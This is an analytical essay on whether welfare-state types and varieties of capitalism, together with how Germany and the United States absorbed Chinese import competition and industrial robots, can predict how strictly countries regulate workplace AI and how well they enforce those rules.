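# Predicting national rules on AI deployment from welfare regimes and past responses to trade and automation shocks

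## Two ways of sorting countries, and the forecast built on them

Governments differ in how tightly they control the use of artificial intelligence by employers, lenders and public offices, and in how well they can enforce those controls. Political economists explain many other differences between rich countries, in pay, training, job security and unemployment benefit, by sorting the countries into a few types. Economists have measured how the same countries coped with two earlier disruptions, a surge of imports and the spread of industrial robots. A forecaster might be able to combine the types with these measurements to predict which states will write strict rules for AI and which will have the means to enforce them. Germany and the United States are the natural first comparison because the best-known classification uses them as its two model cases.

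### Markets or relationships

That classification dates from 2001, when the political economists Hall and Soskice, in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*, proposed comparing economies by how firms solve coordination problems, in which everyone gains if all keep their side of the deal but nobody wants to go first. For example, a firm needs workers who will learn its methods and stay, investors who will wait for their returns, and suppliers who will share what they know. Hall and Soskice look at five spheres: bargaining over wages and conditions, vocational training, corporate governance (how firms raise money and who can hold managers to account), dealings with other firms, and relations with the firm's own employees. Firms in a liberal market economy rely mainly on competition, formal contracts and managers' authority. Firms in a coordinated market economy rely more on lasting relationships,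 which unions, business associations and networks of shareholders help to police.

German unions and employers' associations bargain industry by industry, usually following a settlement in engineering. Workers with the same skill then earn about the same across the industry, so firms can't easily lure trained staff from rivals with higher pay. This makes training worth paying for. The same associations and unions also supervise a publicly subsidised apprenticeship system and press large firms to take part. American employers mostly negotiate with workers individually and have no duty to set up a body to represent them. Few will pay to train workers whom a competitor can hire away, so schools and colleges teach general skills and workers build careers by moving between firms.

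Finance differs in the same way. German investors learn how a company is doing from its suppliers, cross-shareholders and industry association, so they can keep funding it through a bad year. American investors depend on published accounts, and a firm whose share price falls may face a hostile takeover. German firms in the same industry set technical standards and do research together, whereas in the United States technology spreads through licences and engineers who change jobs. American top managers can normally decide alone, while German managers need the agreement of supervisory boards that include employees. German managers are also legally required to inform and consult works councils, which employees elect, and to get their consent on some matters.

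The typology claims that the parts of each type of economy reinforce one another. An employer can promise long tenure only if its investors accept low profits in bad years, and investors who watch current profit do better when the employer can lay people off quickly. Countries should therefore cluster, and knowing one sphere should help a forecaster guess the others. Hall and Soskice support this with a chart of employment protection against stock market size, in which liberal economies combine weak job protection with large stock markets and coordinated economies tend to do the reverse. They also cite data on exporters whose currency rose. British firms raised their prices abroad and protected their profits, while German firms held their prices, accepted lower returns and kept their market share.

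Hall and Soskice name six liberal market economies (the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland) and ten coordinated ones (Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Austria). They leave France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey in "more ambiguous positions". The two types are ends of a spectrum, and no real economy matches either exactly.

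### Three kinds of welfare state

*The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (Esping-Andersen, 1990) focuses on citizens rather than firms. It compares welfare states by decommodification, meaning how far people can live decently without selling their labour, and by stratification, meaning how benefits rank people, whether by need, by occupation or as equal citizens. Earlier scholars had ranked welfare states by how much they spent. Esping-Andersen thought this missed the point, since it was "difficult to imagine that anyone struggled for spending per se".

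He measured decommodification for 18 countries in 1980, program by program. For pensions, he gave each country 1, 2 or 3 points on each of four items: the minimum pension relative to normal earnings, the standard pension relative to normal earnings, the number of years of contributions required, and the share of the cost that individuals pay. He doubled the points for the two earnings items, added up all the points, and multiplied the total by the share of old people who draw a pension. The highest possible score was 18, and Sweden scored 17.0. He built similar indices for sickness and unemployment pay, which also count waiting days and how long benefits last. On the combined scale, Sweden scored 39.1, Denmark 38.1 and the United States 13.8, partly because the United States had no national sickness insurance and scored zero on that program. Germany scored 27.7, close to the mean of 27.2.

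The types also differ in how they stratify society. In liberal welfare states, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, benefits are modest and often means-tested, and better-off people are left to buy private cover. In 1980, means-tested relief made up 18.2 per cent of public social spending in the United States and 1.0 per cent in Denmark. Conservative welfare states, such as Germany, Austria, France and Italy, tie benefits to occupation and status and leave much care to the family. Italy had twelve major occupational pension schemes, France ten and Germany six. Social democratic welfare states, mainly the Scandinavian ones, give everyone the same generous rights and depend on nearly full employment to pay for them.

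Hall and Soskice expected the two classifications to fit together, and virtually every liberal market economy does have a liberal welfare state. They reasoned that low benefits suit fluid labour markets and general skills, while earnings-related benefits reassure workers who have spent years learning a skill that only one industry wants. The coordinated economies fit less neatly. Germany and Denmark fall in the same group when countries are sorted by how firms coordinate, but in different groups when they are sorted by what citizens can claim from the state. This disagreement is useful to a forecaster because German and Danish AI rules should look alike if they grow out of relations between firms and workers, but differ if they grow out of what people expect the state to guarantee.

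Later researchers have grouped welfare states differently. *Understanding the role of welfare state characteristics for health and inequalities* reports that Ferrera sorted countries by coverage, replacement rates and poverty rates, and put Italy, Greece, Spain and Portugal in a separate southern group. It also lists Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands as social democratic in Esping-Andersen's scheme, because it follows his decommodification ranking, although his own text names Austria among the conservative states. Anyone who uses an existing "welfare regime" variable has to check which of Esping-Andersen's tables it came from.

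### From institutions to a forecast

The forecast is based on the idea that institutions shape how a country absorbs an economic shock, so its past responses to shocks reveal something about those institutions. The same institutions will then shape the rules the country writes for AI and its capacity to apply them.

The exporters' prices are an example of the first link at the level of firms. Hall and Soskice give a reason to expect the same link in whole countries. They argue that where unions, employers and officials meet regularly, they can agree on a diagnosis of an unfamiliar problem and a response to it, while elsewhere each firm adjusts alone.

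The second link infers a country's institutions from what happened after an import surge, which can reveal differences that its labour law does not. Hall and Soskice explain why, though they were arguing a different point. In their account, formal rules rarely settle an outcome alone, because several outcomes are compatible with the same rules. Which one people settle on depends on shared expectations built up by experience, so two countries with similar statutes can behave quite differently.

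Suppose German industries kept more of their workers than American ones did after a similar shock. The strength of this as evidence about institutions depends on the chance that a coordinated economy would respond that way, divided by the chance that a liberal one would. If German firms kept staff because works councils and patient investors made layoffs unattractive, the ratio is high and the episode is informative. If they kept staff because foreign buyers happened to want German goods, a liberal economy with the same orders would have done the same, so the ratio is close to one and the episode provides almost no evidence about institutions.

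The argument is weakest where it infers AI rules from responses to past shocks. Governments have often dealt with those shocks by compensating the people who were hurt, through benefits, retraining or short-time work pay, without limiting imports or machines. Rules on AI restrict the technology itself. A government that compensates generously may see less need for restrictions, in which case a generous welfare regime would predict looser rules. But voters who want generous compensation may also demand restrictions. Neither typology shows which of these outcomes to expect.

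Hall and Soskice argue that policies requiring detailed knowledge of what firms do work best where business associations and unions can collect that knowledge and firms trust them with it. Liberal market economies lack such bodies and get further with market incentives, and often with deregulation. This argument bears more directly on a state's ability to apply AI rules than on how strict the rules are. Their logic can even suggest weaker rules in a coordinated economy such as Germany. They expect governments to support new international rules only if the rules don't harm the institutions behind their firms' success, so a German government might well resist an AI rule that hampered its manufacturers.

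Testing this forecast requires defining several terms. Deployment regulation means rules on using AI systems, for example in hiring, management, credit or public services. It includes a duty to tell job applicants that software has ranked them, but not a duty to test a model before selling it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the provider is the one that builds or sells it. Strictness is how binding and broad a state's deployment rules are as written, and how heavily they penalise breaches. Governance capacity is the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and workplace institutions that a state can use to make the rules work.

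Strict law and capable enforcement don't always go together. A state can pass a demanding law and give the enforcing office a handful of staff, or run a capable inspectorate with little law to enforce. A single law can also provide both, as in Germany, where works council law binds deployers and puts people inside the firm who notice a breach.

### Where six countries stand

The usual indicators of regime type are union density (the share of employees who belong to a union), bargaining coverage (the share covered by a collective agreement), the strictness of dismissal rules, and spending on active labour market policy (training, job-search help and subsidised work). Here are the first two, in per cent.

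| Country | Union density | Bargaining coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 14.1 (2024) | about 50 |
| United States | 9.9 (2024) | 12.1 (2020) |
| Denmark | over 60 (2023/24) | about 80 |
| United Kingdom | 22.0 (2024) | 26.9 (2019) |
| Japan | 16.1 (2024) | under 20 (2018) |
| Korea | 13.0 (2023) | 14.8 (2018) |

Most of the union density figures come from *Trade union density rates* (2026), a table by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), which warns against close comparisons because countries count members differently. The Korean figure is from JILPT's *Trade Union Density Rate of Selected Countries*, and the Danish one is from the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage*. The American, British and Korean coverage figures come from Wikiwand's *Collective agreement coverage*, and the upper limit for Japan comes from the OECD's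 *Collective bargaining*. The German and Danish coverage figures are round numbers.

Union density alone would sort these countries badly. Germany, the model coordinated economy, has a lower share of union members than Japan or Britain, a liberal economy. Denmark's share is high partly because union-affiliated funds pay out unemployment benefit there. The OECD points out that membership stays near or above half mostly in countries with this arrangement. Collective bargaining coverage sorts the countries better. A German employer that signs an agreement through its employers' association generally applies it to all its staff, members or not, so a union with few members can still set pay for many people. Membership figures also leave out the support German unions get in elections for workplace representatives, as worker-participation.eu notes.

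The same countries rank differently on dismissal rules and on active labour market spending. The United States has the lightest dismissal rules in the OECD, and Denmark, despite its strong unions, makes dismissal easier than Germany does. Denmark has for years spent close to 2 per cent of national income on active labour market policy, and the United States about 0.1 per cent. Germany falls in between, and Japan spends closer to what the United States does. So Denmark combines fairly loose dismissal rules with very large public support for people who lose their jobs. This fits the idea of compensation without restriction, and it makes Denmark a hard test for the prediction that generous welfare states will restrict AI.

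### Japan, Korea, France and Switzerland

Four countries change group depending on what is measured, and two recent studies add to the evidence that the groupings are inconsistent. Bartha (2024), in *Changes in varieties of capitalism within the OECD between 2010 and 2020*, scored 34 countries from 1 to 7 on prospects for competitiveness, current position in world markets, and well-being at home, and grouped them by whether each score fell below 4. Srakar and Vecco (2020), in *New clustering approach for symbolic polygonal data*, used an algorithm to group countries by people's answers to a survey about starting a business.

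| Country | Hall and Soskice | Esping-Andersen, decommodification, 1980 | Esping-Andersen, stratification, 1980 | Bartha, 2020 | Srakar and Vecco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | coordinated | middle (27.7) | conservative | human capital-based | with Korea and Italy |
| United States | liberal | low (13.8) | liberal | open market-based | with Britain and Japan |
| Japan | coordinated | middle (27.1) | liberal | alone | with the United States |
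| Korea | coordinated | not scored | not scored | government-led | with Germany |
| France | ambiguous | middle (27.5) | conservative | government-led | with the United States |
| Switzerland | coordinated | middle (29.8) | liberal | human capital-based | with the United States |

Japan is the most instructive case. Hall and Soskice call it clearly coordinated, but its companies coordinate within groups that span industries, while German companies coordinate through industry associations. Large Japanese firms supply many of the benefits the state might otherwise provide and have customarily offered many workers lifetime employment. This is why private welfare plays a large role in Japan and why Esping-Andersen finds the country strongly liberal on stratification.

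Esping-Andersen's decommodification ranking gives Japan 27.1, which puts it in the middle group next to France. But the three program scores he prints for Japan, 10.5 for pensions, 6.8 for sickness and 5.0 for unemployment, add up to 22.3. That total would put Japan in the low group, between Canada and Ireland. The other countries' totals match their parts, except for a gap of 0.4 for the United States. So the "conservative" Japan that later studies took from this ranking appears to come from an addition error, and his two dimensions agree about Japan once the sum is corrected.

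Japanese firms consult company unions, which are not backed by any industry-wide body with the reach of those in Germany. A forecaster who expects Japan to handle workplace AI through German-style institutions, because both countries are classed as "coordinated", will probably be wrong, at least outside the large firms.

Korea raises the same difficulty with less data. Hall and Soskice mention it beside Japan as an economy that coordinates through company groups, but leave it off their list of ten, and Esping-Andersen did not include it. Its union density and bargaining coverage are close to American levels, and membership in employers' associations is also low, according to the OECD.

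France fits the theories better than it fits the indicators. Its union density was 10.1 per cent in 2019, about the American level, but the OECD puts bargaining coverage in France and Italy at 98 to 100 per cent in 2018. Hall and Soskice trace French coordination to managers who passed through the same few elite schools and the civil service, and who look to the state for help. They also report that the French state struggles to run schemes that need cooperation among firms, because business associations are too weak to operate them. This suggests that France could pass firm AI laws but have difficulty applying them in workplaces.

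Switzerland has coordinated firms and middling decommodification, but it scores as high as the United States on liberal stratification, largely because of its extensive private pensions and high private health spending.

The survey grouping is the least relevant of the five, since fear of business failure has no obvious connection with who can block a hiring algorithm. It is useful as a warning that groupings depend on what the classifier chooses to compare. Its method, which starts with no theory about labour or welfare, puts France, Japan, Sweden and the United States in one group and Germany with Russia and Uruguay in another. For AI rules, the relevant features are who can bind a deployer and who can see what the deployer does. Bargaining coverage, employers' associations and workplace representation are better indicators of these than a country's group label.

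### Countries that drift

Both typologies draw on twentieth-century data, and critics often say that Hall and Soskice's is too static for economies that have since liberalised. Hall and Soskice did allow for change, and said, following the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, that institutions decay unless people keep reaffirming them in practice. Thelen later gave the fullest account of this decay in *Varieties of Liberalization and the New Politics of Social Solidarity* (2014), arguing that nearly all rich democracies have liberalised, but along different paths. The United States deregulated, and collective protection shrank throughout the economy. Germany dualised, so that workers in core manufacturing kept their collective agreements and works councils while a growing group of others, many of them in services, lost these protections or never had them. Denmark made work more flexible and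 spread the risk through public training and support.

The bargaining figures are consistent with this. Coverage has held fairly steady in most of western Europe, but the OECD names Germany as one of the exceptions, along with Greece and the Netherlands. If Thelen is right about where the losses fell, Germany's ability to enforce AI rules inside firms should be strongest in large factories and weakest in private services, where a good deal of AI use by office workers takes place, and a single national label hides this difference.

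Bartha finds more change, with about half of the 34 countries switching groups between 2010 and 2020. His list put the United States in the same group as Germany in 2010, but by 2020 it was in a new, open market-based group with Britain, Australia and Luxembourg, which looks very like the old liberal type. It moved because its index for future competitiveness slipped from 4.1 to 3.9, and the dividing line is 4. Some of the 2010 placements also clash with the scores printed beside them. Germany scored 3.7 on well-being that year and Japan scored 3.7 on world market position, yet both appear in the group that requires at least 4 on all three indices. Japan's score was still 3.7 in 2020, so its apparent change of group isn't real. The indices also include the age of the population, the ecological footprint and English test scores, which have little to do with how employers and workers bargain.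 For a forecaster, Thelen's evidence on a few countries is a better guide to drift than this count.

Bartha's account of environmental policy is more useful, since it covers a newer field of heavy regulation. He finds that the fifteen older members of the European Union outperform most other countries on what he calls green growth, a factor that combines carbon efficiency, carbon pricing, renewable energy and sewerage. He credits their long experience with coordinated markets, but his own scores fit that explanation poorly. Japan and Korea, both coordinated, are near the bottom with the United States. Germany is below the OECD average, while Britain, a liberal economy that belonged to the Union for nearly all of the decade, is well above it. Membership of the Union may explain as much as the type of economy does. The same problem arises with AI, because Germany, Denmark and France are all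 subject to the EU AI Act and so can't count as three independent confirmations that coordinated economies regulate strictly.

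## How Germany and the United States adjusted to import competition

Chinese exports grew very fast between the early 1990s and about 2010. They reached both the United States, a liberal market economy, and Germany, a coordinated one, which makes the two countries an obvious test of whether institutions shape how a country absorbs a shock. By the best-known estimate, imports from China eliminated about 1.5 million US manufacturing jobs, and the regions that lost them still had lower employment rates in 2019. Trade with China and the newly opened countries of Eastern Europe left Germany with more manufacturing jobs than it would otherwise have had. Most of this difference seems to come from what the two countries were making and selling when the shock arrived, rather than from the German model.

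### Measuring how hard imports hit a region

National totals are a poor guide here, because manufacturing's share of jobs was falling in both countries anyway. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared places inside the United States instead. They divided the mainland into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which people live and work, and estimated how much Chinese competition each one faced between 1990 and 2007. Nobody records which town loses business to a container of Chinese chairs, so they shared out the national rise in imports according to where the competing American workers were:

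exposureᵢ = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lⱼ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lᵢ)

ΔMⱼ is the rise in American imports from China in industry j. Lᵢⱼ is the number of workers region i has in that industry at the start, Lⱼ is the industry's national workforce, and Lᵢ is the region's total workforce. The measure is in dollars of new imports per worker. It is a shift-share measure because it combines national shifts (import growth in each industry) with local shares (the region's initial mix of industries).

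Take two invented regions, Ashby and Benton, with 50,000 workers each.

| | Furniture | Machinery | Local services |
|---|---|---|---|
| National workforce | 100,000 | 200,000 | not needed |
| Rise in imports from China | $2 billion | $0.4 billion | none |
| Workers in Ashby | 5,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Workers in Benton | 500 | 9,500 | 40,000 |

Ashby has 5 per cent of the country's furniture workers, so it gets 5 per cent of the $2 billion, or $100 million. Its 2.5 per cent share of machinery workers adds $10 million. Spread over 50,000 workers, the total is $2,200 each. The same calculation for Benton gives $580. Both regions have a fifth of their workers in manufacturing, so the gap comes entirely from what their factories make. The American study relies on this kind of variation because it controls for the size of each zone's manufacturing sector.

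Imports can also rise for reasons unrelated to China. If Americans want more furniture, they buy more from both Chinese and American factories, so imports and jobs rise together and the imports look harmless. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a stand-in that should move with Chinese supply but not with American demand. They replaced American imports in the formula with Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany. They also used employment figures from ten years earlier, in case firms had already cut staff in anticipation of the competition.

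Suppose those other countries bought $1.8 billion more Chinese furniture but only $0.1 billion more Chinese machinery. This suggests that the surge in US furniture imports was caused by changes in China, while most of the increase in machinery imports was caused by changes in the United States. Putting the new figures into the formula gives a predicted exposure of $1,850 for Ashby and $275 for Benton. The final estimate uses only the part of actual exposure that such predictions account for.

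In a plain regression, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade lowered the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by 0.171 percentage points. With the instrument, the estimated drop is 0.596 points, about three and a half times as large. In the example, the $1,620 gap between the regions would therefore cut Ashby's manufacturing share by 0.97 points more than Benton's, or about 770 jobs if each region has 80,000 people of working age.

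### Where the method can mislead

The 770 jobs are a difference between two places. Ashby may have lost 1,050 jobs and Benton 280, or Ashby may have lost none while Benton gained 770. The regression would give the same result in both cases because anything that affects every region equally drops out. A critic writing for the think tank AEI argues that readers have therefore widely misunderstood the American research, taking comparisons between places for a measure of what trade with China did to the whole country. The criticism is fair, and the researchers make the same point in later work. In 2013 they did convert regional gaps into a national total, arguing that a country with such a large trade deficit probably lost jobs outright. The German total of 442,000 jobs, discussed below, depends on the same step. Both totals are less reliable than the regional gaps used to calculate them.

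The instrument also requires assuming that either the shifts or the shares are as good as random. For the shifts, this means that the industries in which Chinese exports surged weren't already heading for trouble for some other reason. For the shares, it means that a region's initial mix of industries is unrelated to anything else that later affects its jobs. The second assumption is hard to believe of a furniture town, which may also lose jobs to automation or a fall in house building. Autor and colleagues rely on the first, and they tested it by checking whether the zones that China would hit later were already losing manufacturing jobs. In the 1970s those zones were doing slightly better than others, and in the 1980s there was only a weak negative relationship between later exposure and manufacturing job growth.

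The instrument would also be invalid if demand rose in every rich country at once. This is most likely for computers, and dropping them raises the estimated loss from 0.596 to 0.68 points. Dropping steel, flat glass and cement, which a housing boom might have affected, gives 0.57. Dropping clothing, footwear and textiles gives 0.51, so the result doesn't depend on a few industries that China came to dominate.

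The usual margins of error treat distant regions as independent observations, but two furniture towns a thousand miles apart aren't independent, because they face the same national shift in import competition. Econometricians have since developed margins of error that account for this. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) reports that these refinements don't change the basic conclusions about regional employment. It also finds little sign of spillovers from shocks in other commuting zones.

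### Lasting losses in American regions

Chinese import exposure rose by $1,140 per American worker in the 1990s and by another $1,839 between 2000 and 2007. Autor and colleagues estimated that each additional $1,000 lowered the manufacturing share by 0.596 points. This implies a fall of 0.68 points in the first period and 1.10 in the second, together 44 per cent of the actual decline. But some of the increase in imports came from American demand. Counting only the 48 per cent they could attribute to Chinese supply, they reduced the figure to 21 per cent of the decline, or 1.53 million jobs.

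Under standard trade theory, losses from import competition should be spread thinly, because workers such as furniture makers find other jobs or move to other cities. Neither happened much. Between 2000 and 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile of import exposure lost 4.5 per cent more of its manufacturing workers than one at the 25th percentile, and its employment rate fell by 0.8 percentage points more. Weekly earnings also fell, and more people began receiving disability and other benefits.

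The 2021 study followed these zones to 2019. The shock had stopped growing long before then, with China supplying 23.4 per cent of American manufacturing imports in 2010 and 23.6 per cent in 2018. The losses still grew for several years after 2010, and employment rates in the exposed zones didn't recover. Import competition lowered the manufacturing employment rate by 1.54 percentage points over the period, and 86 per cent of that loss carried through to the overall employment rate. The damage lasted longest in places with few college graduates and a narrow range of industries.

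*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) complicates the earlier findings, using Census Bureau records from 43 states that follow individual workers from job to job. The table gives the effect on a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above the average. The rows for jobs are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000, and the last row is in percentage points.

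| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | just over −1 |

The places exposed to import competition ended up with more jobs but a smaller share of their residents in work, because their populations grew faster than employment. The new jobs were mostly in health care, education, shops and restaurants, which tend to pay less than comparable factory work. More than 95 per cent of the net gain in jobs went to college graduates, and about three-quarters went to women. Native-born white and Black adults without degrees bore the losses. Former factory workers were more likely to stop working or take lower-paid jobs, and less likely to move away, than similar workers elsewhere.

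The two studies report different effects on population. The 2021 paper found slightly fewer working-age people in exposed zones, with a clear fall among those aged 25 to 39. The 2025 paper found about 5 per cent more working-age people, or 3 per cent after allowing for earlier population trends. The studies use different data, and the 2021 paper has a much fuller set of controls. Both found that the employment rate stayed down, so it is a safer measure for comparisons with Germany than job counts, which would make American regions look fully recovered.

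### Losses and larger gains in Germany

*The Rise of the East and the Far East* (Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum, 2013) applied the American method to German regions from 1988 to 2008. It added trade with Eastern Europe, which grew rapidly after the Iron Curtain fell, and a matching measure for exports, which divides the rise in German sales to the East among regions according to where the exporting industries employed their workers. The instruments use the trade of eight other countries, excluding the eurozone, Germany's neighbours and the United States because economic conditions there might affect German regions directly.

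In Germany, each extra €1,000 of imports per worker lowered the manufacturing share of the working-age population by 0.19 percentage points, and each extra €1,000 of exports per worker raised it by 0.40. Over twenty years, import exposure rose by €6,147 per worker and export exposure by €7,060. Imports therefore lowered the share by 1.17 points and exports raised it by 2.82. The share still fell from about 16 per cent to 12, but trade slowed the fall.

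Dauth and colleagues make the same cautious adjustment for demand as the American study and estimate a net gain of about 305,000 manufacturing jobs. Including gains outside manufacturing, mainly in business services, they estimate that 442,000 full-time jobs wouldn't have existed without this trade. Regions that made cars and machinery did well, but regions specialised in industries that competed with imports lost jobs, including some outside manufacturing.

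Almost all of the effect came from trade with Eastern Europe. When Dauth and colleagues estimated the effects of the two regions separately, an extra €1,000 of net exports to Eastern Europe raised the manufacturing share by 0.87 points. The estimate for China was 0.08 points, and its margin of error easily includes zero.

Dauth and colleagues explain this by what Germany traded in 1988. In the thirty industries where Chinese imports grew most, Germany already tended to run a trade deficit, so there were few German jobs left to lose. In textiles, imports from China soared while imports from Italy, Greece and Turkey fell by almost as much, so China largely took sales from other foreign suppliers. Imports from Eastern Europe, such as steel and car parts, grew most in industries where Germany had been a net exporter. They displaced German workers, but the same industries were gaining customers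 in Eastern Europe. Dauth and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The correlations are strong (−0.48 for China and +0.48 for Eastern Europe), but each covers only thirty industries.

A follow-up study by the same economists, covering 1993 to 2014, also estimates that the trade preserved German factory jobs, but the number is smaller, between 128,000 and 259,000, according to a summary by the labour research institute IZA. This range includes only manufacturing jobs taken by young entrants and returning workers, so it isn't a straightforward correction of the 442,000 figure.

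In *Adjusting to Globalization in Germany*, Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum (2021) followed 2.4 million manufacturing workers over two ten-year periods from 1990 to 2010. Workers who started in exporting industries had lasting gains in earnings, about half from their original employer and half from moving to another firm in the same industry. Import competition had only a small effect on earnings overall. But workers who lost their jobs in a mass layoff recovered more slowly if their industry competed with imports, and low-skilled workers with long experience in one industry did worst.

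### A different response or a different shock?

Each euro of import competition did less damage on average in German regions than in American ones, but the losses look similar where foreign competitors went after industries that Germany was good at. Dauth and colleagues put the American loss, converted to euros, at roughly 0.8 points per €1,000, against 0.19 in Germany. The German figure averages over Chinese textiles, which displaced almost nobody, and East European car parts, which displaced many people. For imports from Eastern Europe alone, the estimated loss is 0.97 points. That estimate comes from a regression that leaves out trade with China, and its margin of error is too wide to conclude that German regions did worse than American ones.

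There is no sign that German services took in displaced factory workers more readily than American services did. In the 2021 American study, zones exposed to imports lost manufacturing jobs and gained none in other sectors, so total employment fell by about as much as manufacturing employment. German regions exposed to imports lost 0.19 points in manufacturing and 0.13 in other sectors, a total of 0.32, though the loss in other sectors is only marginally significant. Few people moved away in either country. In both, the shift to services came largely through new entrants to the workforce, and older factory workers seldom switched successfully.

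The best evidence for a distinct German response is that registered unemployment didn't rise in regions exposed to import competition. Dauth and colleagues suggest that short-time work and training schemes may have limited the effect. Short-time work can't fully explain why unemployment didn't rise, because people on it still count as employed and total employment fell. Some of those who lost jobs must have entered training programmes, which keep them out of the unemployment figures, or left the labour force. This is a difference in how the state treats people who lose their jobs, and a forecaster can't use it to judge whether German firms protected jobs.

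Dorn and Levell find that, across countries, manufacturing jobs fell most where growth in exports did not match growth in imports. Britain and the United States had the largest losses, while Germany and Switzerland, which sold far more to China, had smaller ones. According to studies that Autor and colleagues cite, Japanese regions specialised in industries with rapidly growing Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because many of the imports were parts for Japanese factories.

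This split matches Hall and Soskice's, with two liberal economies on one side and three coordinated ones on the other. A supporter of their theory could say that institutions produced the exports. Hall and Soskice argued that long job tenure, apprenticeships and patient investors suit firms that improve complicated products step by step, as makers of machine tools and cars do. If so, holding exports constant would remove part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

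This objection has some force, but it is less useful for forecasting AI rules than it seems. Even if German institutions shaped which industries the country had when the shock came, that wouldn't show that works councils or unions changed what employers did once orders fell, which is the behaviour that might carry over to AI in the workplace. Luck also played a large part, because a machinery industry in the middle of Europe gained a huge new market next door in 1990, and no American institution could have produced an equivalent. The German gain is therefore weak evidence about how coordinated economies respond to shocks.

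A fair comparison would take German and American regions that made similar goods, such as car parts, and faced the same rise in imports per worker in goods their country had previously exported. It would also match them on export opportunities, or at least estimate the effects of imports and exports separately in both countries. The regions would need similar unemployment at the start, because finding a new job is harder in a slump. German reunification makes this difficult for the early 1990s. Researchers would have to track the same outcomes in both places for the same number of years, preferably the employment rate and the original workers' earnings. They shouldn't control for union agreements, works councils or job protection, because those are the differences they want to test.

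The coefficients of 0.8 and 0.19 are probably in comparable units, although the 2013 German paper describes its exposure measure as imports per manufacturing worker and the American measure is imports per worker of any kind. The reported averages suggest that the German description is a slip. German imports from China rose by about €50 billion, and the average exposure of €2,490 implies about 20 million workers, far more than Germany ever had in manufacturing.

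### Chinese cars and machinery

Germany may now be getting a shock closer to the American one. In the 1990s and 2000s, China sold Germany textiles and toys and bought its cars and machines. Chinese firms now make and export good cars and machines themselves, so they compete with industries in which Germany has long had a surplus. The estimates for Eastern Europe suggest that this kind of competition destroys many jobs, and this time rising sales to the same country aren't making up for them. German exports to China fell from about €107 billion in 2022 to about €81 billion in 2025, according to the Federal Statistical Office, while imports from China were about €170 billion in 2025.

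The import formula would miss much of the current shock, because a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart that loses a customer in Shanghai or São Paulo to a Chinese rival faces no new imports at home. Dauth and colleagues tried a version of their measure that counts Eastern competition in the other eurozone countries to which Germany exports, and the estimated effect on jobs was nearly the same. A study of the current shock would have to extend that version to markets worldwide, including China.

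The Federal Statistical Office counted nearly 50,000 fewer people working in the German car industry in the autumn of 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of about 6 per cent, and about 2 per cent fewer in machinery. These raw counts don't show how much China contributed to the losses. Energy has cost German factories more since 2022, the United States raised tariffs in 2025, and electric cars need fewer parts and fewer people to assemble them. Separating these causes would take a regional comparison like the earlier ones. It would also take time, since the worst American job losses came years after the imports did.

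How the jobs are being cut is more informative about institutions. In December 2024 Volkswagen and the union IG Metall agreed to cut more than 35,000 jobs in Germany by 2030 without compulsory layoffs, relying on measures such as early retirement. In the United States, much of the job loss from Chinese imports came through factory closures. The theory of coordinated economies predicts agreements like Volkswagen's, and this one is stronger evidence for the theory than the export boom was, because the shock is much more like the American one.

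Volkswagen is only one company, and an unusual one. The state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of its voting rights, and its works council is among the strongest in Germany. Smaller parts suppliers and machinery firms are a better test of how Germany adjusts, because many of them have weaker worker representation and less money to pay people to leave. If they cut staff as abruptly as American furniture makers did, Volkswagen's bargain will be better evidence about large German manufacturers than about Germany as a whole.

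## How countries adjusted to industrial robots

Robots allow a fairer comparison of Germany and the United States than imports do, because firms in both countries installed the same kind of machine in much the same industries. American regions that specialised in robot-using industries ended up with fewer jobs overall. German regions also lost factory jobs, roughly two for each robot, but they gained about as many in services, and existing factory workers became more likely to stay at their plant. German plants kept more of their workers where unions were stronger. This is the most direct evidence that institutions had an effect, but the numbers behind it are shaky. Across eight European countries, the type of economy doesn't predict which places lost jobs.

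### From coefficients to jobs per robot

The robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, which surveys the firms that supply the machines. It defines an industrial robot as an automatic machine that can be reprogrammed for several tasks, such as welding, painting or packing, so a lift or a conveyor belt doesn't count. The federation reports robots by country and industry but not by region, so economists estimate each region's exposure with the shift-share method. They use robot adoption in other European countries as the instrument.

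Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of Americans in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017), in *German Robots*, repeated the analysis for 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. They then converted both countries' results into numbers of jobs, using an estimate of 0.37 points for the United States from the same American research.

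| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, as each study counts them | 60,000 | 28,120 |
| Robots added, at one per thousand workers | 60 | 28.1 |
| Estimated fall in jobs as a share of population | 0.37 points | 0.0595 points |
| Jobs lost | 370 | 59.5 |
| Jobs lost per robot | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Jobs covered | all | manufacturing only |

The German region has so few workers because the data leave out civil servants and the self-employed, which makes the raw coefficients misleading. The American coefficient is six times the German one, but the American loss per robot is only three times the German loss.

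The last row of the table matters more, because the German 2.1 covers manufacturing alone, while the American 6.2 covers every job in the region. The estimate for all German jobs is a fall of 0.019 points, or about 0.7 jobs per robot, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dauth and colleagues add in a footnote that the American loss in manufacturing alone is well above 6.2. This is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings, which also include losses in construction, shops and personal services, so manufacturing can account for only part of the 6.2. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), a revised German study, puts German displacement at about half the American level, which is more plausible.

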